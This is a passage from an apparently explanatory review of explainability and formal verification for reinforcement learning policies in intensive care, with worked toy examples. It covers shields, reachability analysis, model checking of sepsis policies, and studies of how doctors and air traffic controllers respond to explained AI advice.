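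A dosing system could have a similar problem. R-LLMC, the sepsis system, writes a rationale after it chooses a treatment. If developers retrained the writing model on doctors' ratings, the ratings might rise without any change in the doses. Visual explanations can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Huber and colleagues note that researchers often adjust the settings of saliency methods by hand until the maps look reasonable.

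### States that nobody examined

An explanation can also be faithful in the cases it covers and miss the dangerous ones. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network, and a committee reads a small decision tree that matches the network in 99 per cent of decisions. Over 20 independent decisions, the chance that the two differ at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. Suppose also that whenever they differ, the network gives a stable toy patient a large dose that does not appear in the tree, and that each such dose has a 20 per cent risk of harm. Those doses alone would harm about 4 per cent of patients over the 20 decisions.

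Reviewing the network's decisions one by one takes a long time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects one decision in 100, the committee has to examine 299 random decisions. For an error that affects one in 1,000, it has to examine 2,995. Cases from past records also leave out states that patients would reach only under the new policy.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the policy itself, which avoids the errors of a simplified copy. Starting from one state, the method finds the connected region of similar states in which the policy chooses the same action, and the smallest changes to the starting state that would lead to a different action. The search is exact for problems with discrete states, but it covers only the states around one decision. A large region shows that small measurement errors would not change the advice, but it doesn't show that the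 advice is good. For example, a policy that gave every toy patient a large dose would have the largest possible region.

### Finding misleading records

If the training records are misleading, even a faithful explanation will only describe what the policy learned from them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way for doctors to find some of these problems. Instead of explaining a recommendation, it explains the estimate of how good a policy is, by identifying the records that affect the estimate most:

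influence of a record = | estimate without the record − estimate with all records | ÷ | estimate with all records |

A record is one step of one patient's treatment. Repeating the evaluation once for each record left out would take too long, so the team derived formulas that give each record's exact influence for several common methods. In their experiments, they counted a record as influential if removing it changed the estimate by more than 5 per cent.

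If an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment that the policy would choose next, there is too little data to evaluate the policy. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the record shows a typical response to treatment. In a simulation of chemotherapy, the method flagged nothing when the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth. In a second case, which had too little data and an error of 38 per cent, it found an influential record that led to a state where no similar patient had received the policy's next treatment. In a third case, with an error of 23 per cent, it flagged patients whose response was clearly unusual.

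The team then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure on real intensive care records. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of the 6,863 recorded steps, and the team showed those six to an intensive care specialist.

One step, which alone had an influence of 29 per cent, contained a single very low blood pressure reading, after which the patient received no treatment. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and normal pressure before and after, so the specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. In another step, a patient suddenly deteriorated but seemed to receive fluids only at the next step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the team corrected each record, the step was no longer influential.

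A list of forbidden doses would not have caught either problem. A specification covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and the best argument for explanation as a safety tool is that an expert looking at the right evidence may notice others. But the study relied on one specialist, and nobody could check the corrections against what had happened. If the low reading was real, replacing it with a normal one removed a true event from the data.

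The method also misses errors that are spread over many records. In the earlier example of 400 patients, doctors gave a drug with no effect mostly to the severely ill. An evaluation that ignores severity estimates 91.5 per cent survival for a policy of giving no drug, which is 14 percentage points above the true figure of 77.5 per cent. Removing one of the 17 deaths among untreated patients raises the estimate only to 92.0 per cent, an influence of about 0.5 per cent, so the method would flag none of these records. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an evaluation can fail in many ways that their checks do not cover.

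### Can explanations make a policy safer?

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, go further and argue that explainability can produce safety. Their system learns to estimate a finished policy's future reward and future risk, then draws the policy as a graph of grouped states and actions labelled with both estimates. Developers use the graph to find high-risk states and force bad actions there to see what goes wrong. They can then add a shield that replaces any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

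The tests used simulated programs that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Forcing bad actions at half of the high-risk states made an unprotected program about 72 per cent less safe, and adding protection made it considerably safer under the same attack. However, the graphs correctly predicted only 63 per cent of the original program's actions and 32 to 34 per cent of the protected programs' actions. The improvement came from the added protection, which would work even if nobody read a graph. The graphs only helped developers decide where to look.

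People also have to be able to recognise a bad policy from its explanation. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four programs to play Ms. Pacman with different goals. One earned rewards for eating dots, for example, and another lost points for every moment it stayed alive. They asked 100 people to identify each program's goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

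| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When shown saliency maps, people most often mistook the self-destructive program for the one that ate dots. With the reward forecast, people identified it about half the time, because it was the only program with negative rewards. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey, and engineers with more time might do better.

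### Explained, verified, both or neither

A policy is verified if someone has proved that it meets a safety specification under an environment model. Since explanation and verification are separate, there are four possible combinations:

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | The repaired decision tree for simplified Pong, which a solver proved never loses | The navigation programs that Shefin and colleagues describe with graphs |
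| **Opaque** | A neural network whose actions all pass through a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues | The network that Ren and Liao trained to imitate doctors treating sepsis |

Ren and Liao's network scored well on past records despite its faulty response to rising lactate. A shielded network can be just as hard to understand, but a hospital can still rely on it to satisfy the specification, provided the environment model is accurate. But if the specification omits a hazard, nobody can find the omission by reading the network.

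The Pong tree had both advantages. It took a solver to find the tree's fault, but the solver could check only for lost balls, the only failure in the specification. If a tree of the same size recommended drug doses, a doctor might read it and object to a rule that nobody had thought to forbid.

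## Can safety be proved, and can the proof be explained?

A solver could check the small Pong tree one region at a time. Many learned policies are neural networks, which don't come with such a list of regions, but researchers can still prove some of their properties. Some proofs cover only what the network recommends. A proof that harm is unlikely also has to account for what happens to the patient or machine afterwards.

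### Bounds on what a network recommends

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of possible outputs. Take a toy network with two inputs on a scale from 0 to 1: x, which rises as blood pressure falls, and y, which rises with lactate. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and recommends a drug if m is above zero and waiting otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + y − 0.9)

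h₂ = max(0, x − y)

m = h₁ − h₂

A patient's readings are x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, and each could be wrong by up to 0.1. The true value of x is then between 0.5 and 0.7 and that of y between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ is between 0.5 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The score m is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which proves that no measurement error of up to 0.1 in each reading can change the recommendation.

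If the readings could be wrong by 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, which does not prove safety. The true minimum is 0.25. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x = 0.45, with the largest h₂, which requires x = 0.75. Splitting the range of x at 0.6 solves the problem by raising the bound to 0.10 in one half and 0.25 in the other.

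Large networks can need a huge number of such splits. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) notes that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every large network. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), verification has advanced rapidly but does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

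A verifier can also check a rule for all patients at once. Suppose a hospital requires the drug whenever x is 0.7 or more. At x = 0.7 and y = 0, m is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the toy network breaks the rule and recommends waiting for a patient with very low pressure and normal lactate. The proof for the first patient was correct, but it covered only a small region around that patient's readings.

Festor and colleagues' four hazard definitions are rules of this type, so in principle a hospital could check a network against them without a model of how patients respond. Such a proof would show that the network never recommends the listed combinations, but not that the doses it does recommend are safe.

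### Following the system over time

Reachability analysis adds the effects of the actions. It starts with the set of all possible starting states, S₀, and calculates every state the system could be in after each step:

Sᵢ₊₁ = all states f(s, π(s)) for s in Sᵢ

Here π is the policy and f gives the state that follows an action. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that number of steps.

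*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to decision trees. It represents the set as boxes and cuts each box along the tree's thresholds, so every piece has a single action. It then calculates where each piece goes and encloses the result in a new box. The new boxes can be slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

The six trees tested balanced a pole on a cart almost perfectly, averaging at least 490 out of 500. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. Another tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 random starts would have about one chance in 8,300 of revealing the fault. All six passed a ten-step check, which is as far as Bastani and colleagues' proof for this task went.

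König and colleagues then used the failures for training, tracing each unsafe box back ten steps and starting half of the new training runs from there. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 when they retrained from ordinary starting positions. The average score fell from 496 to 423. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. On an easier task, driving a car out of a valley, in 53 of 60 runs they proved that the policy reaches the goal from every permitted start, compared with 46 with ordinary retraining.

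These are small problems with known physics. The pole-balancing task has four state variables, compared with 48 in the AI Clinician, and no randomness after the start. Its policies were decision trees rather than neural networks. In the toy blood pressure problem, every action at low pressure can lead to harm, so the reachable set contains harm after one step and every policy fails the test.

### Certificates

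A barrier certificate can prove that a system will stay safe indefinitely. It is a function B that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every starting state. If the policy always leads from a state where B is at least zero to another such state, the system can never become unsafe. Suppose that giving more than 10 litres of fluid in total is unsafe, and that a policy gives at most half of the remaining allowance at each step. If B is 10 minus the litres given so far, each dose reduces B by at most half, so B never becomes negative.

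A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it shrinks at every step. If a policy always halved the gap between a patient's pressure and the target each hour, the size of the gap would be a Lyapunov function. For a neural policy, it is hard to find a suitable function and to check that it shrinks from every state other than the target. The check also requires knowing how the system responds.

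Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, use a barrier function to correct a policy while it runs. They first use a method with probabilistic guarantees to search for regions of inputs where a neural network acts unsafely. A controller then changes any action that would take a water drone into those regions or towards an obstacle. In a simulator, collisions fell from 11.2 per cent to zero for an ordinary policy, and the share of successful trips rose from 84 to 87 per cent. The simulator result does not prove that collisions are impossible. Like a shield, the correction leaves the network unchanged.

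### Calculating the probability of harm

Probabilistic model checking suits problems where some risk is unavoidable. Once a policy has fixed the action in each state of an MDP, only chance determines what happens next, and software can calculate the exact probability of an event. The best toy policy's 3.6 per cent risk of harm over six steps is one such probability. Users write their questions in a temporal logic, which can express the order of events, so they can ask how likely a patient is to recover without first going into shock. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random, as the best policies under a limit on average harm often do.

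In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a neural policy for treating sepsis. The environment model, ICU-Sepsis, had 717 states in this study, including an artificial starting state. The network had four layers of 512 neurons, far more than the networks in the work by Bassan and colleagues. Network size hardly matters for model checking, because the software runs the network only once in each state.

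Gross first calculated what any policy could achieve in this model. Survival ranges from 63.3 per cent under the worst policy to 87.51 per cent under the best. No policy can reduce the chance of a spell of low blood pressure below 52.7 per cent. At least 5 per cent of patients die without ever entering a state in the top quarter for organ failure.

The neural policy reached the maximum survival of 87.51 per cent. This is less surprising given that Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy calculated by the model checker. During further training, a shield replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. Further queries showed that 21.6 per cent of patients survive without receiving either drug, and that 54.1 per cent at some point receive the maximum fluid dose with no vasopressor.

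Gross contrasts these exact probabilities with the statistical estimates used for the AI Clinician. But the model is built from the same kind of hospital records, so its transition probabilities are still uncertain. For example, the minimum survival of 63.3 per cent depends on the benchmark's default assumption about rarely recorded treatments, and would be far lower if those treatments were fatal.

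The result also covers only one set of readings per patient group, the group's average. A real patient's readings differ from that average, so the network could recommend something different for that patient. A hospital could avoid this by giving the network the group average instead of the patient's own readings, but it would lose the detail that makes a neural policy attractive.

### An explanation of a verified policy

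Gross also tested which inputs the policy relied on. The fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states, and removing it reduced survival more than removing any other input. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Measuring survival alone could not have revealed this. On a ward, the last dose also depends on whether the doctor followed the previous recommendation, so the policy could make poor recommendations after a doctor overrules it.

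The evidence for that interpretation is incomplete. One of the tests shuffled the fluid values between states, which creates combinations absent from the model. An input with much larger numbers than the others can also dominate such a test if the inputs are not on a common scale. To find out whether the policy follows its last dose, an engineer could change that dose while keeping the patient's condition the same and see whether the next recommendation changes.

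*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduces the other test, which removes an input and calculates the outcome again. In an obstacle-avoidance task, removing one coordinate reduced the chance of avoiding a collision from 68 to 25 per cent. In a taxi task, removing one coordinate of the passenger's location did not affect the chance of completing two jobs. This method measures an input's effect on safety, whereas a saliency map measures its effect on the network's output. But cutting an input's connections is equivalent to setting it to zero, and a blood pressure of zero would mean that the patient was dead.

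### Readings that guarantee the same advice

A formal explanation is a set of readings that is enough to guarantee the recommendation. Bassan and colleagues define it for a set of inputs E as follows:

for every input x that has the patient's values on E, policy(x) = recommended action

The inputs outside E can take any value. An explanation is minimal if removing any reading from it breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer readings.

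The earlier policy gives a vasopressor if either blood pressure is low or lactate is high. For a patient with both, replacing one reading at a time made each appear unimportant. A formal explanation avoids that mistake because either reading alone guarantees the treatment, but it would normally show only one of them. A doctor who saw "low pressure" and then learned that the pressure reading was wrong might expect different advice, although the high lactate would still trigger the same treatment.

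A standard way to find a minimal explanation is to start with every reading fixed and free them one at a time. After each reading is freed, a verifier checks whether any combination of values for the free readings could change the action. If so, the reading just freed goes back into the explanation.

In the toy network with x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, the explanation needs both readings, because the network recommends waiting if either one is zero and the other keeps its value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a weaker guarantee, in which the free inputs can move only a limited distance from their actual values. If that distance is 0.3, either reading alone is enough. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it holds only for patients similar to this one, and a display should make that clear.

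Bassan and colleagues extend these explanations to sequences of actions. They tested small networks, with two layers of 8 or 32 neurons, that guided a robot or navigated a grid. Some facts carry over from one step to the next. The target does not move, for example, so its position has to be fixed only once. For one eight-step path through the grid, fixing 5 of the 64 readings was enough to guarantee every move.

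The paper's best method for finding the smallest explanations in the grid took 39 seconds on average and listed 7 readings. Explaining each step separately took 4 seconds but listed 35. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating which inputs matter, often chose readings that did not guarantee the actions, and their accuracy fell sharply for longer sequences.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* makes the search easier by changing the network to an additive model, which processes each input in a separate small network and adds up the results. This cuts the number of verification queries from exponential to logarithmic. The drawback for medicine is that a purely additive score cannot represent a drug whose benefit at low pressure depends on the patient's lactate.

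None of these guarantees covers what happens to the patient. In the toy problem, after the five lucky cases, the policy gives every stable patient a large dose. A verifier could correctly prove that the policy always recommends a large dose when pressure is stable, even though that dose harms one patient in five.

### Explaining what a shield allows

Rieder and colleagues address this gap by explaining the risk itself. They calculate a shield from an environment model and a safety specification, then sort the states into four classes:

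- **Safe:** every action is within the risk limit.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the limit and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the limit, but no harm has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the specification has already been broken.

In the toy problem, with a 5 per cent limit over two steps, low pressure and stable pressure are both critical, because the shield blocks at least one action in each. With a 2 per cent limit, low pressure becomes dangerous, because no action there meets the limit.

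Three kinds of tree then explain the shield. The first-level tree sorts every state in the model into its class and represents the shield without error. A second-level tree covers the states in one leaf of the first tree and gives the permitted actions, or the least risky action if the states are dangerous. The path through both trees gives the reason. In a driving example, the first tree shows that the state is critical because an obstacle is 3 to 10 metres away, and the second shows that the car must brake because the distance is under 5 metres.

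The third tree shows what could go wrong after a blocked action. The software assumes that someone takes the blocked action and then always chooses the safest action available. It finds the most likely paths to harm and adds them to the tree until their total probability exceeds the limit. These paths are similar to what *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) calls a counterexample, a minimal part of a model that contains the forbidden behaviour.

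For the large volume of fluid in the toy problem, the third tree would show a stable patient becoming overloaded with fluid and then coming to harm. That would be much more useful to a doctor than a message that the treatment is unsafe.

Rieder and colleagues give an example from a game about crossing slippery ice. The shield blocks a move north from one square because the move's risk is above the limit of 0.075. The displayed paths have a total probability of 0.08, but this is only a lower bound on the risk because the software stops adding paths once the total passes the limit. A doctor could easily mistake such a figure for the full risk, so a medical display should give the full risk beside the tree.

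The table shows how many nodes the trees had in the driving and aircraft tasks.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
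| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

For the largest task, an appendix gives slightly different sizes, just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the second-level trees. With either set of sizes, someone asking about one situation has far less to read than a tree of 555 nodes. A committee reviewing the whole shield may not benefit, because a first-level tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if 12 of them needed a second-level tree of average size, the full set would have about 598 nodes.

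The trees were small partly because people had supplied useful quantities for them to test. In the driving tasks, these included the distance that would remain if the car accelerated and whether it had room to brake. Rieder and colleagues say that adding one more quantity would drastically shrink the tree for the largest task, but defining it requires more expert knowledge.

### What the trees leave out

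The trees show which actions the shield permits, but not why the policy chose one of them. In a toy example, the shield permits both waiting and a small dose for a stable patient. A doctor who asks why the system recommends waiting would learn only that waiting is allowed. Reward decomposition could compare the two actions, but without a formal guarantee.

Both the guarantee and the explanation also depend on the finite environment model being correct. In the largest driving task, Rieder and colleagues set the permitted risk to zero, but the shielded program crashed a few times during training because the model did not match the simulator exactly. The trees exactly described a shield that allowed crashes. Rieder and colleagues did not test whether people understand the trees, and list a user study as future work.

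Rieder and colleagues presented what they describe as, to their knowledge, the first framework to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. Taken literally, this claim is too broad. Bastani and colleagues had proved by 2018 that a readable tree never loses at simplified Pong, and Gross and Spieker had combined model checking with an analysis of individual inputs in 2024. It is more plausible that Rieder and colleagues were the first to explain a shield's decisions through linked trees covering the state, the permitted actions and the paths to harm.

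### What a patient or a power grid would require

The main obstacle to proving safety for patients is the environment model. To be 95 per cent confident that a treatment harms fewer than 5 per cent of patients in a given state, a hospital needs at least 59 cases, even if none of those patients is harmed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In ICU-Sepsis, most combinations of state and treatment have 20 records or fewer. Hidden confounding could remain however many records there were.

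The explanation should also distinguish dangerous treatments from those whose risks are unknown. A cautious shield may block a treatment only because it has too few records of its use, and a tree that labelled that treatment "unsafe" would mislead the doctor. None of Rieder and colleagues' four classes covers this case, so a medical version would need a fifth.

Clinicians would have to supply the quantities that the trees test, such as accumulated fluid or the change in lactate since the last dose. The third tree would also have to account for doctors who do not choose the safest option afterwards. Otherwise, it would understate the risk of a treatment that depends on careful follow-up.

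Engineers know the physics of power grids and can calculate how a change in supply affects each line. They can also describe paths to failure in familiar terms: one line trips, a second overloads, and part of the network loses power. But a grid with 100 lines, each at low, normal or high load, has 3¹⁰⁰ possible states (about 5 × 10⁴⁷), too many to store a shield for. Engineers would have to group states or leave out details, then show that the smaller model never makes an action look safer than it is on the real grid.

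## What do people do with recommendations and explanations?

A proof about a policy's recommendations does not cover what a doctor or an operator does with them. People may follow dangerous advice, reject good advice or act on only part of it. Designers add explanations partly to help people tell good advice from bad, and experiments with doctors and air traffic controllers have begun to test whether the explanations help.

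### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for written cases, in what appears to be the first large test of explained advice from a reinforcement learning system. In the baseline condition, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with an explanation.

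The explanation listed the five readings that came closest to the average for the patient's group in the AI Clinician's table. Doctors could see how the patient was typical of the group, but not why the dose suited that group.

| Added information | Change in fluid, ml an hour | Change in vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
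| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant under the two AI conditions but not under the other doctors' doses. The measure counts increases and decreases alike, so two sets of doctors would differ somewhat even if they saw identical information. The 70 millilitres in the first row suggests that this background variation is large. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 90 millilitres the advice caused, but adding the explanation did not increase the change.

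Senior doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 1.97 out of 5, and doctors in training rated it at 2.22. Neither these ratings nor a doctor's general attitude to AI predicted how closely the doctor's doses matched the explained advice. A hospital therefore could not tell from doctors' ratings whether an explanation affected their prescriptions.

The extra information also made doctors' prescriptions vary more from one another when the suggested dose was higher than doctors usually gave, and less when it was lower. A hospital that introduced such a system to standardise care could therefore make care less consistent for some patients.

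### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The written cases had no agreed correct dose, so researchers could not use them to measure overreliance, which requires advice that most experts would call wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, wrote such advice and tested it on 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse.

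Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed both drugs. The doctor then saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation and prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe.

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations through. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92 per cent, because it also counts requests for a senior opinion. But doctors made such requests in 40 per cent of cases before they had seen any advice, so a request does not show that they had noticed the danger.

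Even 83 per cent is probably higher than a hospital should expect. The unsafe recommendations were extreme, such as a steep rise in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and leaky heart valves, and the doctors were under no time pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. People can do much worse when errors are harder to see. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

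How often doctors stopped safe advice also matters. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, but suppose the share in a working system were 1 in 100. Among 1,000 recommendations, doctors who behaved as in the experiment would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so about 97 per cent of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Doctors would probably stop fewer safe recommendations if the system were usually right, but they might also stop fewer unsafe ones.

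A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a score that runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose 0.20 micrograms of vasopressor, saw a recommendation of 1.00 and settled on 0.28 would score 0.1, having moved a tenth of the way towards the recommendation. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the unsafe doses were so far from normal that the same fraction could mean a much larger change. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, against 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses moved more after safe advice, by 80 millilitres an hour against 40 after unsafe advice.

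The doctors most swayed by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help. Junior doctors asked in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent, so a hospital that gave such a system to junior staff would need someone available to answer them. Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to do this. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

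### Where the doctors looked

If explanations help people catch bad advice, doctors should study them more closely when the advice looks wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with the 19 doctors from the simulated ward whose eye movements the equipment could follow. The screen displayed four explanations at once:

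- a sentence on how much better the recommended action's Q-value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important readings
- the three training records with the most influence on the advice

Doctors' eyes fixed on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That gap could be due to chance, but with so few doctors, the test could have missed a real effect. In the full study, doctors did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. They may have compared the recommended dose with the one they had just prescribed, which they could do without the AI's explanation.

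Every recommendation came with all four explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors would have stopped fewer unsafe recommendations without them. The researchers also invented the recommendations and explanations rather than generating them from a policy, so the experiment could not test whether a faithful explanation exposes a policy's faults.

Doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the training records at only 1.4. Such records can show when advice rests on very few patients, so the low rating may reflect how the system presented them. As in the earlier experiment, ratings predicted behaviour poorly, since doctors did not look longer at the explanations they rated more highly.

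Some explanations may be easier to use as a check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports a more favourable result for people reading chest X-rays with AI. A reader can immediately compare a marked area of an X-ray with the image, while a doctor at the bedside has no comparable way to check a difference between two Q-values.

People may also pay little attention to whether an explanation is right. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses about a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate, and showed them alerts for which two explanation methods named different causes. The clinicians did not mind much as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the interviews was accurate, but clinicians on a ward would not yet know whether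 an alert was, and conflicting explanations could be a reason to look more closely.

### Following part of the advice

Doctors usually make finer choices than whether to accept or reject a recommendation outright. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients from hospital records, one without advice and three with it. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had rebuilt on newer data, and they chose moments when it disagreed with what most doctors had done.

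| Response to the advice | Clinicians | Decisions it did not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiated, accepting some parts and changing others | 12 | 18 of 36 |
| Considered it, then accepted or rejected it as a whole | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Trusted it, always accepting at least part | 2 | 0 of 6 |

Clinicians who negotiated might accept the vasopressor but add fluid, keep the drug but change the dose, or try fluid first and wait a couple of hours before deciding on the vasopressor. This is sensible bedside practice, but the estimate behind the recommendation no longer applies to the treatment given. Each Q-value in the AI Clinician is for a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses over four hours. A doctor who follows only part of the recommendation has chosen one of the other 24 combinations, possibly one that the policy ranks low or that rarely appears in the records.

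Negotiation can also produce a treatment that is neither the recommendation nor existing practice, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence does not allow for. Clinicians in the study chose the same treatment as the majority of senior doctors in 63 per cent of cases without advice and 50 per cent with it. Their full agreement with the AI was 33 per cent without seeing its recommendation and 42 per cent after seeing it. The differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the advice led some clinicians away from the usual treatment without leading them to the recommended one.

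Explanations improved clinicians' opinions of the system more than they changed decisions. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, when a chart showed which readings had placed the patient in a group, but everyone saw the plain text version first, so some of the increase could reflect growing familiarity. They agreed with the AI about as much with the chart as without it.

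The clinicians also read the chart as a reason for the treatment, when it explained the grouping. One rejected the advice because a low level of urea nitrogen, a blood marker related to kidney function, made no sense to them as a reason to start fluids. Another had expected central venous pressure to matter and spent extra effort guessing why it was missing.

Clinicians also objected to the policy's design. Its third level of fluid was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several would not commit to four hours of a risky treatment without checking its effect sooner. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. An explanation of the existing inputs could not supply that information, but a system could identify which missing test would be most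 likely to change its advice.

### Air traffic controllers and plant operators

Air traffic controllers face a similar problem when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Any of several heading changes may resolve the conflict, and controllers have their own preferences. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested advice that came with explanations on 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden.

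The advice came from three sources. One imitated the individual controller, a second imitated the group, and a third used Q-learning without regard to anyone's preferences. The Q-learning program chose settings such as how far ahead to look and how much distance to keep between aircraft, and a conventional avoidance method turned them into a new heading. Controllers saw the advice at one of three levels of detail:

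1. a line showing the new heading
2. the line with a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict
3. the line and diagram with a sentence giving the distance that the advice aimed to keep

More detailed explanations had no significant overall effect, though acceptance tended to be lower, probably because controllers could now see how far the target distance was from the one they preferred. Westin and colleagues split the controllers into halves by the size of this difference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose preferences were close to the Q-learning advice typically left its distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

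The explanation failed by the usual measure, acceptance, but if its purpose was to help controllers judge whether the advice suited them, this is the clearest sign in these experiments that an explanation worked. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers formed the two halves after collecting the data, each half contained only seven or nine people, and the pattern did not hold for every measure. The experiment also included no deliberately unsafe advice, so it did not test whether controllers would use the extra detail to catch a dangerous heading. CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, an account of the project from the EU's research information service, reports that controllers were reluctant to act on the advice without inspecting it first.

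In industrial control, decision support may help operators more by telling them where to look than by giving reasons. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, put 47 people in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had a system that used an expert-built diagram of causes to identify faults, then used reinforcement learning to recommend specific control settings. The study reports that people with this support perceived a lower workload and were more aware of the situation. Since the system combined fault detection, written procedures and recommended settings, the comparison does not show which of them helped. People may also have felt less burdened because they relied on the system too much.

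### Offering several good options

In a survey of 57 clinicians reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 79 per cent agreed that overreliance puts patients at risk. The same share said that understanding an AI system's output makes them trust it more. If explanations mainly raise trust, designers may need to change the form of the advice instead of adding explanations.

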